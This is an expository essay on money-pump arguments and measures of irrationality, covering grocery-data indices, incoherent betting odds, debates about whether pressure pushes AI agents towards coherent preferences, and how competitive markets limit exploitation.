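Before the MPI, economists mostly used an efficiency index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1967. It is based on how much of a shopper's budget we would have to ignore for the purchases to look consistent. Ruth spent $10 when the other basket cost $8. If we pretend she had only $8 to spend each week, her choice no longer reveals a strict preference for her basket. Her efficiency is therefore 0.8, meaning that she wasted 20 per cent of her budget. Carl's efficiency is 0.98.

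The two measures agree for Ruth and Carl, but they disagree in an example of three purchases from Echenique and colleagues. Here is that example with convenient numbers and a shopper called Ivan.

| Month | Price of apples per pound | Price of pears per pound | What Ivan buys | What he pays | What the next basket in the chain would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $0.10 | 1 lb of apples | $10 | $10 |
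| 2 | $0.10 | $10.00 | about 0.99 lb of each | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 100 lb of apples | $100 | $1 |

In each of the first two months, Ivan had just enough money to buy the next month's basket instead. In the third he paid $100 when he could have bought the first month's basket for $1. The exploiter makes nothing in the first two months and $99 in the third. Ivan spent $120 in total, so the MPI is 82.5 per cent. More extreme prices can bring the MPI arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

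Afriat's index is 1, which means no waste. With a fraction of a cent less in each of the first two months, Ivan couldn't have afforded the next basket, and his purchases wouldn't have revealed any cycle. Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link in the cycle, however large the other differences are, whereas the MPI adds up all the differences.

Afriat's index correctly shows that a tiny mistake could explain Ivan's record, but the MPI is the better guide to what his pattern of buying cost him. He could have bought the same three baskets for $21 by buying the 100 pounds of apples in the second month, when they cost ten cents a pound.

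Among the real households, the measures agreed moderately well. When the researchers compared pairs of purchases, the typical waste was about 2.4 per cent on Afriat's measure and about 6 per cent on theirs. The correlation between the two measures fell from 0.78 for pairs to 0.52 for chains of four, as expected if Afriat's index leaves out more differences in longer chains.

### Two kinds of pump

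Suppose a shopper buys one candle and one cake in November, when each costs $1, and two of each in December, when each costs $2. In November, an exploiter could buy two candles and two cakes for $4 and sell her one of each for $2, losing $2. In December, he could sell her the two candles and two cakes for $8 and buy one of each for $4, leaving him with a $2 profit overall.

But there is nothing odd about buying more candles and cakes at Christmas, even at higher prices. Lanier and colleagues use a case like this to separate two kinds of money pump. In one kind, the exploiter may lose money on some trades as long as he comes out ahead. In the other, which they call a constrained money pump, he has to make money on every trade. The exploiter can pump Ruth in both ways, but he can pump the Christmas shopper only if he may lose money in November.

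Each kind corresponds to a different idea of what it means to maximize utility. If a record of purchases allows no constrained pump, it passes the usual consistency test, and we can describe the shopper as getting the most utility she can from each period's budget. The Christmas shopper passes because she never spent enough in November to afford December's basket.

A record that allows no pump of either kind meets a stricter standard, which mathematicians call cyclical monotonicity. We can then describe the shopper as maximizing her utility minus what she spends, with a dollar worth the same to her at every purchase. Equivalently, we can describe her as having the same utility function in every period and dividing one overall budget among the periods to get the highest total utility. The Christmas shopper fails this standard because she bought more when prices doubled, which we can't explain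 if her tastes were the same in November and December.

Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump as the most that an exploiter could make from a whole record of purchases. He may give the shopper's baskets to different periods in any order, provided he uses each of them once. If σ(t) is the period whose basket he buys in period t, then

total money pump = the largest possible value of Σ pₜ·(xₜ − x_σ(t))

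over all such reorderings. It is $4 for Ruth, 40 cents for Carl and $2 for the Christmas shopper.

Their main result is that this amount is also the least the shopper can have wasted. For each utility function she might have, we can work out how much less she could have spent to get the same total utility. The smallest of these savings equals the total money pump, and so does the smallest amount of utility minus spending that she can have missed out on. If all we know about Ruth's tastes is that they didn't change, we can still conclude that she wasted at least $4. The constrained version works the same way, but allows the shopper to spend no more in any period than she actually did. By that measure the Christmas shopper wasted nothing.

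This gives the money pump a better claim to measure irrationality, since it doesn't depend on anyone actually doing the pumping. How often a shopper is inconsistent also matters. But Echenique and colleagues calculate the MPI for each violation and take a household's mean or median, so a household with one violation of 6 per cent scores the same as a household with fifty of them. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, recommend the largest and smallest MPI instead, mainly because the mean and median are hard to compute.

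This waste may not come from inconsistent preferences. In a later version of their paper, Lanier and colleagues describe a shopper with consistent preferences who weighs each purchase against its cost but goes by out-of-date prices. How much she wastes depends on how fast prices change. Suppose 90 per cent of any deviation from a price's usual level carries over to the next month. If her prices are one month old, she wastes 10 per cent of what she could save by responding to prices, and if they are two months old, 19 per cent. If last month's prices are no guide to this month's, she wastes all of it.

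### Offers the shopper never received

All these measures use the prices that shoppers happened to face, so a small loss may only mean that nobody offered them the trades that would have cost more. Ruth's two baskets would look consistent if prices hadn't changed between the weeks. This is a serious limitation in many studies because incomes varied much more than prices. If one year's budget can buy everything that another year's can and more, choices in those two years can't reveal an inconsistency.

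Even when an inconsistency shows up in someone's choices, its measured size may greatly understate how much she could lose. Suppose Hanna prefers the beach to the city, the city to the mountains and the mountains to the beach, and would pay up to $500 for each swap to the destination she prefers. One year, only the beach and the city have rooms left, and she chooses the beach for $2,000 over the city for $1,990. The next year she chooses the city for $2,000 over the mountains for $1,990, and in the third she chooses the mountains for $2,000 over the beach for $1,990. Her MPI is $30 out of $6,000, or 0.5 per cent. If she considered each offer on its own, an exploiter who sold her the swaps one at a time could charge her almost $1,500 a round.

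The purchases show only that Hanna would pay at least $10 for each swap. How close this lower limit is to her actual margins depends on the prices. If the beach had cost $2,010 in the third year, her index would have been zero. An index also doesn't measure how many times an exploiter could repeat a cycle, and repetition is what makes some pumps unlimited.

The index can also overstate a shopper's exploitability. The exploiter who took $4 from Ruth had to know what she would buy the following week and at what price, and she may not have known that herself. Money taken by using knowledge she lacked doesn't count towards her exploitability. If she went off apples over the weekend, the $4 doesn't measure an inconsistency at all. The MPI is best understood as a measure of what a shopper wasted, in hindsight, if her tastes didn't change. A household with an index of 6 per cent might lose much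 more than that to a determined exploiter, or nothing.

### Putting a rate on inconsistent bets

Statisticians have a similar way of measuring inconsistent probabilities. Suppose Tess pays 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 55 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.10 and will get back $1 either way. This is a Dutch book like the one with the Red and Blue tickets, and her ten-cent loss would grow with the stakes in the same way.

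Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, remove the effect of the stakes by dividing the sure loss by the amount one party risks. For each ticket, Tess puts in 55 cents and the seller 45, and the winner takes the dollar. Over both tickets, she risks $1.10 and he risks 90 cents. Her rate of loss is 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent, and his rate of profit is 10/90, or about 11.1 per cent.

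*How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives an example in which the two rates lead to different choices of bets. Exactly one of three things will happen, and a buyer will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for $1 tickets on them. If a seller sells her all three, she pays $1.50 and gets back $1, so he has risked $1.50 to make 50 cents, a profit of a third. If he sells her only the first two, he makes at least 30 cents on a risk of 70, which is about 43 per cent. The seller therefore gets a better return by leaving out the third ticket, but the buyer's guaranteed loss is a larger share of her own stake when she buys all three, 33 per cent instead of 23.

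The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that rates like these reflect only a person's worst mistake. Suppose Tess also pays 55 cents for each side of a bet on 50 different tennis matches. A seller could now take $5.10 from her instead of ten cents, but the amount she risks has grown in the same proportion, so her rate of loss is still 9.1 per cent. If she pays 70 cents for each side of one more match, her rate jumps to 40/140, or 29 per cent, and correcting all her other mistakes would not lower it.

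Staffel prefers to divide the loss by the largest single bet. With $1 tickets, Tess scores 0.10 if she is wrong only about the rain, and 5.10 if she is also wrong about the 50 matches. Each score is also the total amount by which she would have to change her probabilities to make them coherent, so every mistake adds to it.

Staffel argues that a lower score benefits Tess, since people who can't be perfectly coherent can still gain by getting closer to coherence. Someone with incoherent probabilities can always adjust them in a way that makes them more accurate, whatever happens, and also reduces the sure loss. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts most of this but denies that the sure loss measures how well someone's probabilities guide their decisions.

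His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, but gives both heads and tails a probability of 20 per cent. Someone could buy two tickets from him for 20 cents each, one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and one that pays $1 if it lands tails, and be sure of making 60 cents. The nearest coherent probabilities are 50 per cent each, and if he adopts them nobody can exploit him.

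Joshua now has to choose between two options. One pays $3 on heads and $4 on tails, which is worth $3.80 on average given the coin's real chances. The other costs him $1 on heads and pays $6 on tails, which is worth $4.60. If he goes by his 20 per cent for heads, he takes the better option, but once he has moved to 50 per cent, he takes the worse one. He can no longer be exploited, but he loses 80 cents on average. Being incoherent doesn't reliably help him, since he would also have chosen the worse option if he had gone by his 20 per cent for tails. But by moving to 50 per cent he gives up the only accurate probability he had.

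Joshua should keep 20 per cent for heads and raise tails to 80. Staffel doesn't claim to tell people which of their opinions to change. If Joshua knew nothing about the coin, moving both probabilities to 50 per cent would be sensible. Konek argues that two changes can reduce the sure loss equally while one helps and the other hurts. He suggests measuring the practical value of probabilities by how good the resulting choices are, and shows that people can still improve practical value and accuracy at the same time if the two measures are similar enough.

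Babic, a decision theorist, raises a different problem. Learning something new can make an incoherent person more incoherent. Suppose Tess will pay 11 cents for a $1 ticket on "windy and wet" and 11 cents for one on "windy and dry", and will sell a ticket on "windy" for 20 cents, so she can lose two cents. Her prices for a calm day are coherent, at 40 cents for wet, 40 for dry and 80 for calm. Then she learns that tomorrow will be windy and updates in the standard way, dividing the 11 cents by 20. She now pays 55 cents for rain and 55 for no rain, and can lose ten cents. If she had learned that it would be calm, she would pay 50 cents for each and lose nothing. So if we judge how rational Tess is by how much she can lose, our judgment depends on whether she learns that it will be windy or calm. Gustafsson, who denies that there is rational luck, would say that she was irrational before she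 saw the forecast, and that the possible two-cent loss was enough to show it.

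## The view that small losses still push agents towards coherence

Carl's inconsistent fruit shopping cost him 40 cents on $20. That gives him a reason, worth 40 cents, to shop differently, even if he might well shrug at the loss. Grace thinks that reasons like this amount to a force towards coherence. She was discussing the argument, which Thornley attacks, that capable AI systems will end up maximizing expected utility. Critics objected that such arguments don't rule out any behaviour. Grace replied that behaviour the arguments permit "may still be discouraged by them".

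### Four conditions for a change

Mr. S. can lose money because of his preferences, but it doesn't follow that he will change them. AI Impacts lists roughly four conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- it can detect the flaw;
- the realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority;
- the possible loss moves it to become more coherent;
- it is able to change its own preferences.

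A cycle can be hard to detect because it involves several preferences at once. Mr. S. has only three contracts to compare, but an agent with strict preferences among 100 options has 4,950 pairs. If the agent had a full list of those preferences, it could easily check them by counting how many other options each one beats. The preferences would be free of cycles only if the counts ran 99, 98, 97 and so on down to zero. But if its preferences are only tendencies spread through a brain or a neural network, it has no list to check.

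Grace's question differs most from Gustafsson's on the second condition. Gustafsson thinks the chance of meeting a dean makes no difference to whether Mr. S. is rational. But it greatly affects whether Mr. S. will change his preferences, because a dean he never expects to meet gives him no practical reason to do so.

People also fail to change their preferences when someone points out the flaw. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence because the second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both. Grace calls people "insistently incoherent" about this.

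Grace thinks the force towards coherence isn't overwhelming, since hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. AI Impacts concedes that the force may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant". But Grace is cautious about inferring too much from humans, because computers have already done things that took us that long, and the force's strength depends on how hard it is to reform. People may also have had reasons to seem inconsistent, because hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

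### Repairs that cost more than they save

Grace describes three ways in which losses from incoherence could change what agents are like. An agent might reform itself, whatever produces it (such as a designer or a training procedure) might correct it, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it. She works out only the first. She says she hasn't thought the others through but expects them to be similar, although the three processes in fact respond to different things.

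An agent that reflects on its preferences responds to losses that it expects and minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mr. S. expects to lose $100 to deans over the rest of his career. Each hour he spends sorting out how much rank and salary matter to him costs $10 of his time and halves his remaining expected loss. The first hour saves him $50, the second $25 and the third $12.50. A fourth would save only $6.25, so he stops, still expecting to lose $12.50.

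If he had expected to lose $1,000, he would have worked for six hours and stopped with an expected loss of about $15.60. Whatever the initial loss, he stops once the remainder falls below $20, because another hour of work would save him only half of it, which is worth less to him than the hour. Higher stakes make him work longer, but he never becomes fully coherent, and the stamp collector who stands to lose one cent never starts.

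Repairing an inconsistency is worthwhile only while the loss this prevents exceeds the cost of the repair. That loss depends on how much the agent would lose to each pump and how many pumps it expects to meet. An agent can therefore rationally keep a large inconsistency that nobody is likely to exploit and fix a tiny one that loses it money every day.

The agent may also find an easier way to stop its losses than repairing its preferences. One commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a creature might install a simple hack against a particular pump, which would relieve the pressure on its preferences. For example, Mr. S. could stop answering the dean's calls. This takes almost no effort and ends his losses to the dean, but his preferences are still cyclic. Resolute choice has a similar effect, because if Mr. S. can reliably refuse to pay for what he already has, he has little left to gain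 from changing what he wants.

Software can be copied, so an inconsistency too small to matter to one copy may well matter to the owner of them all. Suppose a million copies of a program each lose a cent a day. No single copy would have reason to spend an hour on the problem, but together they lose $10,000 a day, and the owner could correct them all at once.

### What a trainer corrects

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument started much of this debate, was thinking mainly of this outside pressure. He argued that strong enough optimization should eliminate violations of coherence that are "so easily computed as to be humanly predictable". *Agency and Coherence*, an online post about how such pressures arise, quotes an example of his. An agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Because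 the agent ends up with one apple fewer, a training process that rewards having more apples will tend to remove the habit, even if the agent doesn't notice the flaw, mind it or know how to change itself.

A trainer responds to its own measure of success, though, and the agent may have a different one. AI Impacts notes that it is then less clear whether coherence adds anything to the trainer's wish for an agent that shares its preferences. Grace gives the example of a program that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The program is coherent, since its preferences may simply depend on the day. Suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the program then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the program even though it is coherent.

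An agent can also have incoherent preferences without losing any resources. A program might prefer a blue screen to a green one, green to yellow and yellow to blue, and cycle through them without spending any apples. A trainer who counts only apples would have no reason to correct it.

The loss must also be large enough to affect training. If an agent's score varies between attempts by far more than it loses through inconsistency, the trainer may need a great many attempts before the loss makes any difference. *Agency and Coherence* adds that a model trained alone meets only the traps its surroundings happen to contain, so it faces weaker pressure than it would among other agents looking for its weak points. The post suggests that even this weaker pressure adds up with enough training.

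### Losing ground to a rival

*Agency and Coherence* describes a population of self-copying creatures to show how competition could favour coherence. The creatures have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some creatures cycle through the same situations. Others never double back, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. Once these are common, the pressure towards coherence increases because they can seek out the creatures that cycle and exploit them.

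How fast this happens depends on the size of the loss. Suppose two types of agent start with equal wealth that grows at the same rate, except that one type loses a fixed share s of its wealth each round because of its inconsistent preferences. Its wealth relative to the other type's then halves every ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − s) rounds.

| Share lost each round | Rounds until it has half its rival's wealth |
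|---|---|
| 6% | about 11 |
| 1% | about 69 |
| 0.1% | about 690 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 |

The 6 per cent matches the index of a typical household in the grocery study, though such a household wasn't losing that much every month.

If the two types differed in nothing else, even the one that loses 0.01 per cent a round would eventually have almost nothing compared with its rival. But luck also matters. Suppose chance typically moves each type's wealth up or down by about 1 per cent a round, independently of the other. After 6,900 rounds, the inconsistent type would still be the richer of the two more than a quarter of the time. If it lost 6 per cent a round, luck on that scale would hardly matter.

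Greater coherence may also make an agent slower. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compared a perfectly coherent agent with one that slips on 1 per cent of its steps but takes 1 per cent less time over each. The commenter calculated that the faster agent wins, on average, in any task of up to 68 steps. This is correct if a single slip is enough to lose, because the chance of avoiding one is about 50.5 per cent over 68 steps and just under 50 per cent over 69. If a slip only wasted the step on which it happened, the two agents would be level on average however long the task. The harm done by a given error rate therefore depends on the consequences of each error.

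Losing resources puts an agent at a competitive disadvantage whether or not the agent minds losing them. Someone with perfectly coherent preferences who gives 6 per cent of her wealth to charity every round falls behind as fast as someone who loses 6 per cent to a money pump. Grace therefore expects competition to push agents towards consistency in how they value the resources they need to survive, but perhaps not in their other preferences.

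A critic of Yudkowsky's argument imagined a classroom stock market full of easy profits, because its teenage players don't care about the play money and only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. Someone replied that those players would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people who follow consistent rules. The reply is right about the market, but the market could become orderly without any of the teenagers changing what they want.

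### Whether the push could go the other way

Grace also raises the problem that reform could make an agent less coherent. Mr. S. thinks it is bad to pay $60 for the contract he already has, but he thinks each of the three swaps he paid for was an improvement. He could correct his opinion of the swaps to fit his opinion of the total, but he could just as well conclude that losing $60 is fine, since it amounts to three changes he likes. Grace has asked whether there is some reason that coherence wins out. She has the impression that people do become more coherent with time, and she assumes in her argument, without claiming to prove it, that incoherent creatures often want to reform.

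This problem arises for agents that reform themselves, but not for agents shaped by a trainer who counts apples or by competition for resources, because in those cases the measure of loss doesn't depend on what the agent thinks of the loss.

For beliefs, the guaranteed gain in accuracy that Staffel and Konek both rely on provides a good answer. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, squares the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. Joshua, who gives heads and tails 20 per cent each, scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 however the coin lands. If he moves both to 21 per cent he scores about 0.668, and at 50 per cent he scores 0.5. If he moved from 50 per cent back towards 20, his score would certainly get worse.

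This isn't special to Joshua's numbers. Let s be the sum of someone's probabilities for heads and tails, minus 1, so that s is zero if they are coherent. Let d be the probability for heads minus the probability for tails. Then the score is

½[(1 − d)² + s²] if the coin lands heads, and ½[(1 + d)² + s²] if it lands tails.

Raising d improves the first score and worsens the second, and lowering d does the opposite. The only way to improve both is to bring s closer to zero. Only changes that make the person more coherent can therefore be certain to make them more accurate, which is the kind of asymmetry Grace was asking for.

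As with bets, the guaranteed improvement in accuracy may not be the best one available. Suppose Joshua knows the coin's real odds are 20 for heads and 80 for tails. If he moves halfway to 50 and 50, he scores 0.545 for certain (lower is better). If he moves halfway to 20 and 80 instead, he scores 0.89 on heads and 0.29 on tails, which averages 0.41. Both moves halve the sure loss, from 60 cents to 30.

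Konek proves that a step towards coherence can be certain to improve both accuracy and decisions, provided his measures of accuracy and practical value are similar enough. In his example, someone gives a claim a probability of 90 per cent and its denial 20 per cent, and two well-known scores differ so much that no step is certain to improve both. The proof covers only one claim and its denial, and Konek leaves open why a person's two measures should be similar.

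Preferences are harder to correct than beliefs because there is no fact to be right about, as there is with a coin. Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and he can break this cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the first puts B at the top of his ranking, reversing the second puts C there, and reversing the third puts A there. All three rankings are coherent, and any of them would protect him from the dean. He could even keep the cycle and stop caring about money, and the dean would then have to find something else that he wants to keep. Grace suspects that the right way to correct one's own preferences may not be well defined, and that what an agent does will depend on its design. She guesses that reformed agents will mostly end up much as they started, only less conflicted.

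### Whether coherence rules anything out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that becoming coherent needn't change an agent's behaviour at all. We can describe even a robot that just twitches on the floor as perfectly maximizing expected utility, by giving a value of 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. We can describe any behaviour this way, so knowing that an agent is coherent doesn't tell us what it will do. Grace gives an everyday example in which you pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home. The airline claims to have money-pumped you, but you aren't worried, because you wanted to go to Paris for a while.

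Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, develops the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Her preferences form a cycle if they are about where she is at a given moment, but they need not if they are about the whole course of events, since she may like round trips.

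Ngo argues that neither reading supports a prediction about how capable agents will behave. If agents can have preferences about whole courses of events, no behaviour counts as incoherent. If they can have preferences only about the state of the world at a given moment, the definition excludes ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment isn't enough to determine whether the author has succeeded. Even preferences about momentary states can fit the traveller's behaviour, because she never returns to quite the same state: she is a little older and remembers the trip. We would normally ignore these differences, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them.

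Gustafsson could reply, as he did about Mr. S.'s wish to keep to his plan, that some differences are not reasonable to care about for their own sake. That may settle whether the traveller is rational, but it doesn't help Ngo predict what an AI system will care about. Ngo concludes that we should talk about how goal-directed a system is, and admit that this is partly subjective. He later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his general argument.

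Grace replies that an argument can make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. Grace also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually wants and believes, even if an outsider can invent wants that fit its actions.

Her example is a program, Assistant-Bot, that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access, when the ordinary membership was $5. If Assistant-Bot really wants the user to have money and a good gym membership, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is working against its own aims and has a reason to change, even though an outsider could suppose that it wanted exactly this series of deals.

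Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. The second couple is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but we would expect them to settle the matter eventually and drive off.

Ngo replies that nobody has a satisfactory account of what preferences inside an agent are. Grace isn't sure what should count as one, but suggests a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo says that this is again a fact about behaviour. He compares expected utility with health points, the number in a video game that falls as a character takes damage. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with real health, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go wrong.

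Shah's disagreement with Grace turned out to be small. Shah had meant to argue against the idea that an intelligent system must care about something, and accepted that a system that already cares about something has a reason to become more coherent. Neither of them knows how strong that reason is. A system whose choices can't frustrate any of its preferences has no such reason.

Ngo's question about which differences between outcomes matter is easier to answer when the pressure comes from outside the agent. In training, the trainer's score determines whether the traveller's sunburn counts. Yudkowsky pointed out that training which grades later outcomes gives lower scores to agents that run in circles, so it is unlikely to produce one that values a particular circle. But as one critic replied, this relies on a fact about how people train AI systems, which coherence arguments alone don't establish.

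### Whether the push closes preferential gaps

One of Grace's examples of reform resembles Nora's case more than Mr. S's. In it, a creature is indifferent to exchanging anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. Grace expects that it will probably come to treat a red ball as worth exactly twelve blue ones.

If an agent will buy a red ball for fifteen blue balls and then sell it for ten, a trader can take five blue balls from it in every round. The agent could stop this by valuing a red ball at twelve blue balls. It could also follow Thornley's rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. It would then refuse to sell the red ball for ten blue balls, because it gave up fifteen to get it. It would lose nothing and could keep the gap between its buying and selling prices.

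The creature therefore has a reason to adopt either the rule or a fixed price to avoid a sure loss. Its choice may depend on which takes less effort, since only the rule requires it to remember what it has given up. A fixed price might be easier for a program that makes a million trades a day. Nora, who changes career a few times in her life, can easily remember her old salary. If she forgot it and tossed a coin over each of the recruiter's two offers, she would lose $250 a year on average. She would hardly need to settle how much music is worth to her to avoid that loss.

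A trainer can push against gaps in an agent's preferences even when the agent loses nothing by its own standards. Suppose the trainer gives one point for a blue ball and twelve for a red one. Then the agent loses two points whenever it trades fourteen blue balls for a red one, though it doesn't regard the trade as a loss. Enough training would teach it to trade at the trainer's rate. This pressure arises because the trainer has complete preferences and wants the agent to share them. A trainer who wanted the agent to keep the gap, as Thornley does in his shutdown proposal, would have to score its choices differently.

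Agents with gaps in their preferences can also miss gains, which is why Wentworth and Lorell think such agents have reason to complete their preferences. A rival who collected those gains would pull ahead of an agent that refused every swap it didn't strictly prefer. Competition for money would also work against Nora, because she is sometimes willing to be a musician when accounting pays more. But someone who always preferred music, whatever accounting paid, would fall behind even faster, despite having no gap in her preferences between the two jobs.

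## Whether markets and experimenters collect the loss

Small losses can leave an agent far behind its rivals, but only if something keeps exploiting it. Mr. S. deals with a dean who knows his preferences and controls all three contracts. Most people with odd preferences never deal with anyone like that, and they buy most of what they need from shops that compete with one another.

### Traders who undercut each other

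Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save her life and so would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs her nothing, because shops sell apples to everybody at the same price. But if she thinks only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it, he can charge her everything she has.

Laibson also works through a full pump. Suppose Paula has 3 units of food for this year, 2 for next year and 1 for the year after. This year she values a plan by

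ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are what she eats in each year. She gives the present twice the weight of either later year and expects to go on treating those two years equally. But when next year comes, it is the present, and she gives it twice the weight of the year after.

A trader with no rivals offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units over three years in exchange for 3, 2 and 1. She currently values the two equally, so she accepts. A year later he offers her 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, and she accepts again. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less in every year than she started with, and the trader gains about a third of a unit in total.

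| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Paula's food at the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Several traders can outbid one another for Paula's trades until no profit is left. In this example, they end up exchanging a unit of food in any year for a unit in any other. Paula still changes her mind and makes both trades, but she always has six units in total, so she can't finish with less in every year. At other prices, the market value of her food stays constant, because trading at the going price doesn't change it and traders would remove any predictable price shift between her trades by buying early.

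Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this. In their economy, people trade over time in competitive markets and can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including wrong ones like Paula's. Their preferences must be time-separable but can otherwise be of any kind. Time-separable means, for example, that the value of a meal this year doesn't depend on what you ate last year. In equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with.

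Time-separability excludes people who form habits. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, point out that a consumer whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump, and give another condition that protects her. Roughly, her choices must be ones that somebody with fixed tastes could have made.

The theorem is about tastes that change over time, whereas Mr. S. has all his cyclic preferences at once. But the same kind of competition would remove most of the dean's profit. If several deans could issue all three contracts, they would undercut each other, from $19 a swap to $18 and so on, until the price was close to the cost of the paperwork, and a myopic Mr. S. would lose almost nothing by going round the cycle.

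### Odd preferences that markets leave alone

Competition undermines two money-pump arguments that, according to Laibson, economists use to dismiss unusual preferences. The first is that pumps will bankrupt people with such preferences, so these people won't matter much to the economy. The second is that we rarely see anyone being pumped, so such preferences must be rare. Under competition, Paula keeps her preferences, but nobody pumps her and she doesn't go bankrupt.

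It may even be impossible to detect them. At any prices, Paula spends half of what she has on the first year, a third on the second and a sixth on the third. Somebody with fixed tastes who gave the three years weights of 3, 2 and 1 would do the same. Yariv and Laibson (2004) show in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, that under mild conditions a standard model can explain any pattern of demand in such a market, although the same model may predict badly in other markets. So many ordinary consumers may face almost no pressure towards coherence from exploiters, as opposed to other kinds of loss.

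The theorem doesn't rule out exploitation by a monopolist, and the 2004 version adds an exception for transaction costs. Suppose Paula pays a broker 0.01 units for each of her two trades in the competitive market. The trades cancel out, so the fees leave her with 2.99, 1.99 and 1. She would pay up to about 0.17 units for the first trade alone, but she would have skipped both if she had known that she would reverse it a year later. Yariv and Laibson find that, with transaction costs, a pump is plausible only when people are wrong about their own future behaviour. If the broker has competitors, the fee only covers his costs, so Paula can lose money without anybody profiting from her.

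Competition also doesn't stop people from trading themselves into something worse. Suppose Paula starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and now correctly predicts that next year she will split whatever is left two to one in favour of that year. Since she can't stop this, the best she can do now is eat 3 units, which leaves her with 2 and 1 later. She likes this outcome less than her original allocation, and she will still like it less in both later years. She is in much the same position as the foresighted Mr. S., who paid $20 because he couldn't rely on himself to refuse a later offer. But Paula still has six units in total, so no exploiter has gained anything and this doesn't count as a money pump.

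Hidden fees are a more familiar way to lose money in a competitive market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank account costs $60 a year to run. Half the customers don't think about fees when they open one, and pay $90 a year in fees. The other half avoid the fees with $20 worth of effort. Competition brings the price of opening an account down to $15, at which the bank breaks even. The careless customers pay $105 and the careful ones $35, counting their effort. A bank that charged $60 and no fees couldn't profit by warning the careless customers, because once they understood the fees, they would do better to stay with their current bank and avoid them. Laibson calls this the curse of education. The example shows that a loss can last for years in a market where no firm makes any money from it. It doesn't show that the careless customers are exploitable in the sense used for Mr. S.,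 since the bank knows something they don't.

Competition protects customers only as well as they can tell which offer is better. Laibson reports a model in which customers misjudge each product by a random amount. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from ten firms to a thousand cuts the markup only to about half its original level. If the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the same increase cuts it to a hundredth.

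### Finding a pump

A monopolist who wants to exploit someone still has to find a cycle. The grocery records that Echenique and colleagues studied cover 26 periods for each household, and a cycle can pass through any two or more of them in any order. That makes

Σ C(26, k)·(k − 1)! ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵

possible cycles, where k runs from 2 to 26, C(26, k) is the number of ways to pick k periods, and (k − 1)! is the number of ways to arrange them in a ring. A computer that checked a billion cycles a second would take about 1.4 billion years. Smeulders and colleagues proved that the mean and median money pump index of a household are computationally hard to find, which is a problem for researchers who want to average over all the violations.

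An exploiter doesn't need the average, because one profitable cycle is enough. He can start with the 325 pairs of periods, which were enough to catch almost every inconsistent household in the study. For longer cycles he can use Warshall's algorithm, which starts from the preferences that the purchases reveal directly. It goes through the baskets one at a time, and for each basket Z it records a chain of preferences from X to Y whenever it has already found chains from X to Z and from Z to Y. After 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 steps, it has recorded every pair of baskets connected by a chain of any length. The household is inconsistent if there is a chain from some X to some Y and it also revealed a strict preference for Y over X. The method is fast because huge numbers of long cycles share the same few links, so it doesn't have to check each cycle separately.

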